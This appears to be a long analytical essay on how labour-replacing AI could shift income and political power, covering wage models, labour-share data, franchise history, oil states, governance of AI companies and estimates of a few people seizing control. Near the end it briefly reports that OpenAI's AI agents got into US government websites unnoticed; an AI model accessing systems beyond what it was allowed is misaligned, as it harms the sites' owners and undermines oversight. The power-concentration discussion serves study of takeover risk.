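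Wages can collapse before machines can do everything, and they can also recover. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the one closest to the past century, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated in each period, some always remain, and wages rise indefinitely. In two others, machines learn to do every task, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Growth is about ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last, AI quickly takes over a large batch of tasks, perhaps most office work, then stalls on the harder ones that remain. Wages collapse at first, then rise again once there are enough machines that workers are scarce by comparison.

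The result therefore depends on whether there is a limit to how hard human tasks get. Korinek and Suh think there might be one because the human brain has finite computing power. This is a good reason to expect that machines could eventually match it, but it gives little indication of when. Even if a machine can do a task, it may cost more than a person does. Their simulations show what follows from each assumption about the limit, but are not evidence for either one.

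Humans might keep doing some tasks because people want them to. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If a society reserves enough of them for people, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Customers could have the same effect by paying extra for human cooks, athletes and musicians.

How much this would help depends on who has money to spend. Suppose owners receive 90 percent of all income, reinvest three-quarters of it, and spend a fifth of the rest on things made by people. That spending would be 4.5 percent of total income. In a much richer economy, it could pay a lot of cooks very well, but a strike by cooks would only inconvenience the owners. In an exchange that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Dos Capital*, Patel similarly says he doesn't see why sports and restaurants would hold back the growth of everything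 else. By contrast, a judge can stop a government by refusing to sign an order, so a law that reserves such jobs for people would preserve some influence as well as some wages.

### How far could labour's share fall?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may well raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would get anywhere near 100 percent. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital would have to grow without limit relative to labour.

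Capital stops growing when another machine would earn too little to cover its own loss of value and the return savers require, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. In the example with an elasticity of 2, an extra unit of capital earns 33 percent a year at the start and 13 percent when there are 100 units, and the return never drops below 11 percent. If machines lose 5 percent of their value a year and savers require 3 percent, the return always exceeds the required 8 percent, so capital keeps growing and its share of income climbs towards 100 percent. If the required return is 20 percent, capital stops growing at 6.25 units, with a 56 percent share of income.

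Albrecht thinks the required return could be very high, because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. Cutting-edge AI hardware might plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year, which would bring the required return to about 33 percent. In the example, nobody would then add any capital.

This is a gap in Trammell and Patel's argument, but obsolescence probably matters less than Albrecht suggests. Last year's chip loses value because the same money now buys a better one. This obsolescence lasts only as long as progress continues, and during that time each dollar saved buys more productive capital, which makes a high required return easier to reach.

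Ordinary people would keep much more influence with a capital share of 70 percent than with one of 100 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, a general strike at 70 percent would still cut output by about half, and governments would still have wages to tax. Zvi complains that there is no point in asking how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already replaced it completely. That is fair about the endpoint, but Albrecht is mostly writing about the decades before it, when people could still use their bargaining power to shape what comes later.

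### Whether ownership would still count

All these models assume that owners keep what they own. Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions by "basic math", but he disputes the assumptions, some of which are unstated. They require that people continue to own most of the capital and are able to make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respects property claims of any size forever. Zvi finds it odd to assume this in an essay that recommends heavy taxes on wealth. He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who expects the common understanding of property rights to change considerably if AI brings abundance.

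Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the work on gradual disempowerment, objects in a comment under the essay that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, because new kinds of assets would appear too fast for human investors to follow and AI systems would know more about them. AI that does what its controllers intend would not take the assets for itself, but it could still end up managing money that no living person controls. For example, a rich founder could set up an AI-run trust, tell it to reinvest forever, and then die.

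Weak property rights would not necessarily help people without property. If controlling the AI systems came to matter more than owning shares in them, power would be even more concentrated than share ownership.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if work lost its value, because people might keep power by being able to cause damage instead of by being needed. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. Kulveit replies that the weapons they have in mind, such as engineered viruses, threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government facing such threats would also have a strong reason to watch or restrict its population. Kulveit's argument is stronger, because a threat that would mainly kill other ordinary people is a poor substitute for a strike.

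### Would competition pass the gains to users?

A high capital share does not by itself make AI companies rich, because their profits depend on how much they can charge. Some legal scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, fear that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. Training a leading model is expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap, so a single company might be able to undercut everyone else.

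In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite outside speculation that GPT-5 may have cost OpenAI about $1 billion to train, and compare this with the company's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. The cost of training a model of a given quality also halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $44 million in three years. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research that made the cheap training possible.

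Customers have already gained from this competition. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (roughly, pieces of words) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a company with more users will pull further ahead by collecting more data. Models now improve largely by practising on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on well-designed problems than on users' conversations.

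In one scenario for 2045, the world economy has grown to $672 trillion and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition has cut their profit margins to 1 percent, about what American grocery shops earn, so each makes $100 billion in profit. Together they keep about 0.06 percent of the world's income, and wealth inequality could even fall.

Goldstein and Salib offer this as one possibility among many, and they concede that the gains might go to a company that dominated chips or cloud computing instead of to ordinary people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more pessimistic in *How to Count AIs*, where they see "a good chance" that under current arrangements the returns from automation will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology.

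The argument against monopoly is persuasive as far as prices go, but cheap AI harms anyone who competes with it. If rival companies push the price of machine nursing down to the cost of chips and electricity, patients and taxpayers save money, and the nurse loses her job sooner. She benefits as a customer, but lower prices don't give her the bargaining power she had when she could withhold her work. A six-month lead that hardly affects prices could still matter a great deal to an army, or to a company using its best model to build the next one.

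### What the American figures show so far

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The share can fall even while pay rises if profits rise faster.

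The figure leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it would drop a little if employees became freelancers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* shows that a separate official series for businesses outside farming also reached a record low, so the fall is not specific to one measure.

AI can explain only a small part of the drop in workers' share of income. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the business series at 63.9 percent in early 2000. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Most of the 11-point drop therefore came before companies could buy chatbots. The latest figure is only one to four points below the range of the past decade and a half, and AI is just one of the recent economic changes that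 could explain that gap.

AI could also have raised the profit share without replacing anyone, for instance by bringing chipmakers large orders for new data centres. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, though he saw signs of it among younger and less experienced workers. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he thought much would depend on whether competition makes AI cheap and available everywhere.

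The labour share is a poor test of the models because it could fall for years in both Albrecht's version and Trammell and Patel's. The return on capital would be more informative. If companies keep adding AI and robots and the return after depreciation stays steady, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is probably above 1. If the return drops quickly, labour or something else is still scarce.

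In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Trammell also discussed testing whether capital is starting to reproduce itself. One way would be to add up the human work in every stage of building a data centre or a robot, from mining onwards. If that amount fell towards zero, machines could multiply without more workers, and growth should speed up.

Pay in jobs that machines cannot yet do would help test Korinek and Suh's account. While workers are still scarce, automating office work should raise nurses' pay. If nurses' pay instead falls as former office workers retrain as nurses, the economy may have passed the tipping point. Profit margins at AI companies, chipmakers and their business customers would show who is keeping the gains.

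The output lost during a strike comes closer to measuring workers' bargaining power than any of these numbers. If a week-long walkout in a heavily automated industry reduces output much less than one did ten years earlier, its workers have lost bargaining power, even if their wages have gone up.

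## Historical evidence on states that need their people and states that do not

No government has ever been able to do without its people's work, so there is no direct historical test of what one would do if it could. But governments have needed their people more at some times than at others. They needed millions of soldiers in the two world wars and far fewer later, and some now get most of their revenue from oil. If people gain political influence because the powerful need them, these differences should have affected who could vote and how states treated their people.

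### Why elites shared the vote

A small elite governed Britain in the early nineteenth century. Between 1832 and 1884 it gradually extended the vote to poorer people, even though they were likely to tax it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite did this to avoid revolution. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced the first reform bill in 1831, he told parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did, and that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

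In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor can overthrow the rich and share out the economy, but the fighting destroys part of it. If the rich receive a fraction s of all income, the poor have 1 − s. If a revolt destroys a fraction d, the poor have 1 − d afterwards. Revolt therefore pays when

s > d

or in words, when the rich's share of income is larger than the share a revolt would destroy.

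Suppose a country has 20 rich people and 80 poor ones, with a total income of £1 million a year. The rich receive 60 percent, so each poor person has £5,000. If the poor revolted, destroying half the economy and sharing the rest among themselves, each would have £6,250, so they have a reason to revolt. The rich could buy them off with a 50 percent tax, shared equally among everybody, which would raise a poor person's income to £7,500. But the rich stop paying once the danger passes. If the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, and get transfers only in those years, they average £5,250 a year, less than the £6,250 they could get by revolting now. The vote solves this problem because it lets the poor set the tax every year, including years when they can't threaten a revolt.

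This implies that transfers alone would keep the poor quiet if they could threaten a revolt in more than about half of all years, because everyone would expect the payments to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while a Prussian oligarchy kept control of the government. Britain and France, which had weaker labour movements, extended the vote. By the same logic, AI owners who faced constant unrest might pay people generously for decades without giving them any say.

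In this model, the poor win the vote because they are dangerous, whether or not anyone needs their work. But their work may still matter indirectly. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that industry gave elites a reason to want literate workers living in cities, and that literacy and city life also made it easier for those workers to organise.

AI could raise both s and d. The table shows what happens in the example if the rich's share rises to 95 percent and total income stays the same.

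| Yearly income | Rich receive 60% | Rich receive 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor person, no vote | £5,000 | £625 |
| Poor person, after a revolt that destroys half the economy | £6,250 | £6,250 |
| Poor person, with the vote and a 50% tax | £7,500 | £5,313 |
| Rich person, no vote for the poor | £30,000 | £47,500 |
| Rich person, after the poor get the vote | £20,000 | £28,750 |

A successful revolt would now multiply a poor person's income by ten, and even giving poor people the vote would not prevent one unless the tax could exceed 50 percent. But rebels who captured a data centre might be unable to use its machines if the owners could disable the software remotely, whereas rebels who captured a cotton mill in 1830 had a working mill. If a revolt destroyed 96 percent of the economy, it would leave the poor worse off, even if the owners had been taking 95 percent.

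People in the model also care only about income. If the economy had grown a hundredfold in the meantime, that £625 would be £62,500, and few people that well off would risk being shot to get more.

### Did fear of revolution spread the vote?

Nobody recorded how frightened nineteenth-century rulers were, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked instead at revolutions in other countries, which should alarm rulers at home and encourage their opponents. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark could follow day by day as revolution spread across central Europe. On 18 March, with a crowd outside his palace, he promised reforms that included a wider franchise.

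Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 major ones for their main tests. In twelve western European countries, one more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with a rise of about 30 points in the long run. In a separate analysis of when reforms happened, one more revolution raised the odds of a reform by 75 percent.

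Revolutions also spread ideas, which might have persuaded rulers instead of frightening them. Aidt and Jensen controlled for the number of prominent liberal writers each country had at home and in exile, and the result held. They also tried to control for anything that affected all of Europe in the same year, such as an influential book. This made the estimate slightly smaller and noticeably less certain, which is unsurprising, since a big revolution also affects all of Europe at once. Unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away all of the main result. This is fairly good evidence that fear played a part, though Aidt and Jensen accept that ideas may have too.

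Rulers can also respond to a threat with force. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, they prefer extending the vote to repression only if

c > (a − v) / (1 − b)

where c is the cost of repression to each of them, a is their yearly income when they rule alone, v is their yearly income under democracy, and b is how much they value next year's income relative to this year's. In the example above, a − v is £10,000 when the rich receive 60 percent of income and £18,750 when they receive 95 percent. AI would therefore give owners more to lose from democracy, and surveillance and armed drones could make c smaller as well. Both changes favour repression. The European record gives this some support, because Aidt and Jensen's results fit their prediction that a revolution abroad would do less for the vote in more unequal countries.

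### When states needed soldiers

Soldiers are the clearest case of people the powerful needed. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that when states began replacing mercenaries with conscripts in the late eighteenth century, elites had to make ordinary people willing to fight. To do so, elites began to provide public services and took less for themselves, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017).

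Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, date the rise of the mass army later and credit the railway. Earlier armies lived mostly off the land they marched through, so an army of a million would soon have starved. Railways could supply an army that size with food and ammunition. Across thirteen great powers, the average wartime army grew from about 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth. The average share of the population under arms rose from 1.7 percent in the nineteenth century to 3.4 percent in the twentieth, with a peak of 16 percent. Most of these states had let the rich buy their way out of service, and stopped only after their armies had started using trains.

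Onorato and colleagues cite research that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a large fall in top earners' share of income. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to wider suffrage. These findings fit the idea that states treat people better when they need them.

The need for large armies then faded. Onorato and colleagues find that armies shrank from about 1970, when guided missiles made it possible to destroy a target from far away, though they are more confident in their results for railways than for missiles. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer called up. This suggests that military service was not the main thing protecting people's rights. People can evidently lose one kind of leverage and keep what it helped them win. But both countries still needed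 their workers, and AI threatens to reduce that need along with the remaining need for soldiers.

### Oil states

A government funded by oil gets its money from something most of its people have no part in producing. Political scientists call a state with this kind of income a rentier state. Oil states are therefore the closest precedent for labour-replacing AI, and Drago and Laine rely heavily on them.

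*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. It controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farms employ many people and pay them directly, while wells and mines employ few and pay the state.

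Ross then looked for the reasons. An oil-rich government can keep taxes low, so people have less cause to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also buy support, or pay for more soldiers and police. When Ross added a measure of how much revenue came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent. Military spending accounted for another 6 percent in a smaller sample. The two factors seem to explain a little of the effect, and the tax link disappeared within two or three years. Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

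The study's biggest weakness, reported in a footnote, is that oil no longer has a statistically significant effect when Ross compares each country only with itself at other times. This comparison helps because oil countries differ from other countries in many ways that no list of controls can capture.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) made that comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. They looked closely at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In 8 of them, more resource income went with less democracy, as the theory predicts. In 19 it went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

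Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and objected that a country that becomes more democratic while producing oil might have become even more democratic without it. A fair test therefore needs countries without oil for comparison. They also found that oil states became somewhat freer after the 1970s, but other states gained much more freedom.

Their other objection is that until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it, and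 five times as often as countries producing more than $500 of oil per person.

The later effect still appears when Andersen and Ross compare each country with itself over time, although it is not huge. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by between 1 and 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether the break comes in 1980 or 1984. They think these figures are too low because they average dictatorships, where oil matters, with democracies, where it mostly doesn't. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports an exception in Latin America, where Thad Dunning found that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

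Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, mainly because they have a comparison group. Their explanation also raises a problem for proposals to tax AI heavily and support everybody with the proceeds. In a dictatorship, such a tax would give the rulers the same kind of income that seems to have kept oil autocracies in power. Leaving the money with the companies would weaken the rulers but strengthen the companies' owners.

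Unlike a fully automated country, oil states still need clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order, and most of their citizens could do work that somebody would pay for. AI could remove these limits on rulers' power, so the oil figures may understate the danger to people living under dictatorships. The figures are much weaker evidence about people who already have the vote.

### Why Norway is different

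In 1995, Norway's fuel exports were worth 13 percent of its GDP. That put it 16th on Ross's list of oil-reliant countries, one place above Iran, yet Ross could see no harm to its democracy.

The main difference is that Norway became a democracy before it produced much oil. Nearly all Norwegian men could vote from 1898 and women from 1913, but the country was not yet a significant oil producer in 1970. When the oil money came, Norway had competing parties, a free press and a government that voters could dismiss, so the public had a say in how to use it. Norway put much of it into a national fund. The United States and Canada, both large oil producers by 1960, also had elected governments long before then. Andersen and Ross point to other studies in which oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies.

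It also helped that Norway was already fairly rich. Ross estimates what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. If its income had been $800 per person, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points within five years. At $8,000 per person, the fall would be only 0.16 points.

Norway's history suggests that the best time to decide who gets the income from AI is before most of it arrives, while voters still have other leverage. It also suggests that the same technology could have very different effects in the United States and in China, which has no competitive national elections that this income could corrupt.

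Establishing democracy first does not guarantee that it will last. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 and took the vote away from 2.8 million men two years later. Italy, Germany and Spain all lost their democracies between the world wars. Venezuela held competitive elections for decades while it relied on oil revenue, then elected leaders who dismantled them.

Norway's oil also never replaced its workers. The government still taxes wages, and hospitals still need nurses. Norway shows that a democracy can cope with a windfall, but no democracy has yet had a windfall that also made most voters' work worthless.

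### Has anything but catastrophe levelled wealth?

If voters in a country like Norway kept control, they might want to divide the new wealth more equally. Laine doubted they would succeed, because of Scheidel's claim that only war, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever reduced inequality on a large scale. The Black Death, for example, killed so many people that surviving workers in much of western Europe could demand far higher wages.

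That example depends on workers becoming scarce, and AI would make them less scarce. Mass warfare levelled incomes partly because governments needed millions of people to fight and then taxed the rich to pay for it. These two of Scheidel's four levellers worked at least partly by making ordinary people more necessary, and AI would weaken both. Revolution, another of the four, could still level incomes only if people could still win one.

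Critics mostly dispute the word "only". Milanović argues that peaceful forces, such as wider education, social transfers and progressive taxes, can reduce inequality too. British evidence also counts against the claim. According to figures used by Acemoglu and Robinson, the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, a period without total war, revolution, collapse or plague at home. Economic historians have disputed those estimates, so this evidence is not decisive. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953.

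Both Asian governments were afraid of communist revolution, and Acemoglu and Robinson think fear motivated the British reforms too. A defender of Scheidel could therefore argue that these reforms still depended on violence, but a threat that succeeds without a war is much less gloomy than a war. The critics are probably right that levelling does not strictly require catastrophe. It is harder to find a large levelling in which ordinary people had neither scarce labour, nor votes, nor a believable threat of revolt.

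### People who get paid without working

The best evidence against the premise is that practically every developed country makes large transfers to the disabled and the destitute, as well as to pensioners. Trammell and Ho, who point this out, see no law of nature that would stop such payments from continuing indefinitely after AI.

Their explanation is that rich taxpayers make one another pay. Each pays because the others would punish him if he didn't, through courts and inspectors funded by their taxes. In principle, the owners of an automated economy could keep up the same arrangement, but Trammell and Ho concede that it is fragile. By the same reasoning, robot owners could support everybody through charity, each giving because the others expected it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

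The usual reply is that people who don't work today still have votes and working relatives. Suppose a nurse has a disabled brother who has never had a job. If the government stopped his benefits, she could vote against it, and she and her colleagues could strike. She also pays for the system partly because she expects to grow old and might become disabled. Once AI could replace her labour, she would have no more leverage as a worker than he does, and an AI owner would have little reason to fear ending up like either of them.

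Poor foreigners come close to being a test of goodwill alone, because they generally have neither votes nor relatives in the rich countries that give them aid. Those countries spend only a tiny fraction as much on them as on their own pensioners. Goodwill still has some effect, though. Democracies also pay for the lifelong care of people with severe mental disabilities, including some who have no family and have never voted, and hardly anyone campaigns to end this.

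Unlike foreigners, citizens who had lost their jobs to AI would still have the vote, and they would far outnumber today's pensioners. In a working democracy, that is a good reason to expect the payments to continue. In a dictatorship their votes would not protect them, although the rulers might still pay to keep them quiet, as Saudi Arabia's rulers have done with oil money.

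## Who owns and controls leading AI, and whether governments can check them

The people who control the leading AI systems mostly run companies, so voters can't remove them the way Norwegians could vote out the politicians who managed their oil money. At several of these companies, the other shareholders can't remove them either.

### Shares and votes

Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15 percent of Meta but controls more than half of its votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but own little more than a tenth of the shares. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026.

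Anthropic applied on October 26, 2026 to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Each share sold to the public will carry one vote, but a single special share, owned by a separate company called Founder LLC, will give chief executive Dario Amodei and six other founders 50.1 percent of the voting power (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Amodei owns only about 2 percent of Anthropic, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026), and said in 2025 that the founders had roughly equal stakes. If that is still true, seven people who own about 14 percent of the company will be able to outvote all other shareholders. Without the special share, they would have had only a limited say once the public could buy shares, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

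Ben Mann is not in this group, although Anthropic told Dina (2026) that it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

No shareholder owns a majority of OpenAI. After it restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent, and staff and other investors held the rest. Later investment has probably reduced those percentages, but the Foundation's power comes mainly from a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

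| Company | Who has the shares | Who has the votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, Foundation about 26%, staff and other investors the rest (October 2025) | The Foundation chooses the directors |
| Anthropic | Amodei about 2%, other founders probably similar, investors and staff most of the rest | Seven founders will have 50.1%, but a trust elects most directors |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin a little over 10%, other investors the rest | Page and Brin about half |
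| Meta | Zuckerberg under 15%, other investors the rest | Zuckerberg over half |
| SpaceX | Musk is the largest shareholder | Musk has shares with extra votes |

### What the foundation and the trust can do

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The threat worked because OpenAI could not build models without its employees. If AI did the research, a board could ignore such a threat, but so could a chief executive whose staff objected to what he or she was doing.

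Under the 2025 arrangement, a Foundation safety committee can also order OpenAI to hold back a model. But when the arrangement took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees receive no shares in the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this lack of accountability as the reason for creating the trust. Under the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, and would receive advance notice of certain important decisions.

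The trust will still elect most of Anthropic's directors after the listing, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, and a board can normally replace a chief executive. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, which would weaken its check on Amodei. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a corporate governance body than an AI safety one. Its newest member is Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis.

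Anthropic announced that the trust itself had appointed Bernanke as a trustee. Trustees who choose their own colleagues may well restrain the founders, but they give ordinary people no more say over Anthropic's AI, Claude, than the founders do.

The listing won't give her much say either. Anthropic has five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Her pension fund could never buy more than a minority of the votes. She would gain some information, because listed companies have to publish their accounts and explain who controls them. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so outsiders will know less about its finances until then.

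### Who owns the machines

Most AI companies need other companies' hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over two-thirds of AI computing power, and Nvidia accounts for 83 percent of AI chip sales, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay in a newsletter on AI governance.

Anthropic's filing indicates how much a leading developer depends on these suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Google invests in Anthropic, rents machines to it and competes with it, so it could seriously damage Anthropic by withdrawing capacity. The dependence is mutual, because unused data-centre capacity is expensive for its owner.

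This kind of leverage would remain even if AI replaced human labour, because AI runs on chips. Nvidia and the three big cloud companies are all American, so the US government has legal authority over the owners of most of the hardware.

### How few people decide

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI do what its controllers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. It affects everyone who uses Claude and, if Anthropic is right about the risks, many people who don't. But only the founders, directors and trustees, probably fewer than 25 people, had formal power to reverse it.

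They had less power over the technology than over their own company. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that AI can finish grows by about 30 percent in six weeks, so the delay would have been noticeable if every developer had stopped. But Anthropic's rivals did not stop, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's decision would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

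Anthropic had already explained why it would not go much further alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it wants any serious slowdown to cover the whole industry, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. Fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might together be able to slow frontier development substantially, according to an estimate in Tom Reed's summary of a podcast interview. Competition therefore limits each owner, but it doesn't give anyone outside this group a say in the decision.

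### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments have tools that shareholders lack, such as laws and public contracts. The clearest recent test of those tools on an AI company arose from a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025.

The two sides then negotiated over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

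The Pentagon had issued two designations on different legal grounds, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On August 27, 2026, a federal judge in California struck down the first (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

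On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further challenge. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.

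The dispute shows that an AI owner can refuse the world's most powerful military, at least when the money is small. The whole contract was worth about 0.15 percent of the cash Anthropic later reported. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic sell on its terms, but it could punish the company for refusing, and the punishment also bound contractors who had no part in the dispute. Both sides then had to wait for judges, who disagreed with one another. This is a fairly healthy division of power, although the dispute took place while the Pentagon could still manage without any particular AI company.

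It is harder to say which side ordinary people should have wanted to win. Voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's founders, so there is a good democratic case for letting the law alone decide what the army may do. But both uses that Anthropic resisted would weaken the public's leverage over the government, which would no longer need soldiers who can refuse an order or officials who can talk to a journalist. In this case the company was limiting the state's power over its citizens, so a stronger check on the company would have weakened that limit.

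This limit was weak, though, because it depended on what a few founders believed, and the Pentagon can buy AI from companies that believe something else.

The US government has been much gentler about how companies build AI. On September 29, four days after the appeals court ruled, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties. That same month, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the US markets regulator mid-year. OpenAI did not notice at the time, so an audit run by its own board is a weak safeguard.

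The US government therefore has the power to check AI owners, but in 2026 it used that power most forcefully to get fewer restrictions on its own use of AI.

### The chance that a few people end up in control

A president and an AI company can restrain each other only while they disagree. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post for the research organisation Forethought, estimates the risk from several combinations of leaders, including a president and a company working together.

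The headline figure is a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of both conditions being met would therefore put the overall risk from this source at about 11 or 12 percent.

Most of the 23 percent involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points. According to nonplus, this is because a company would have to overcome its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

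According to nonplus, these figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, about narrower questions. Errors in those inputs compound, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance that one company gets far ahead of its rivals is 40 percent, the chance that its leader then tries to seize power is 25 percent, and the chance that the government fails to stop the attempt is 40 percent. Multiplying the three gives 4 percent. If each guess is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true answer is 13.5 percent, and if each is too high by the same factor, it is 1.2 percent.

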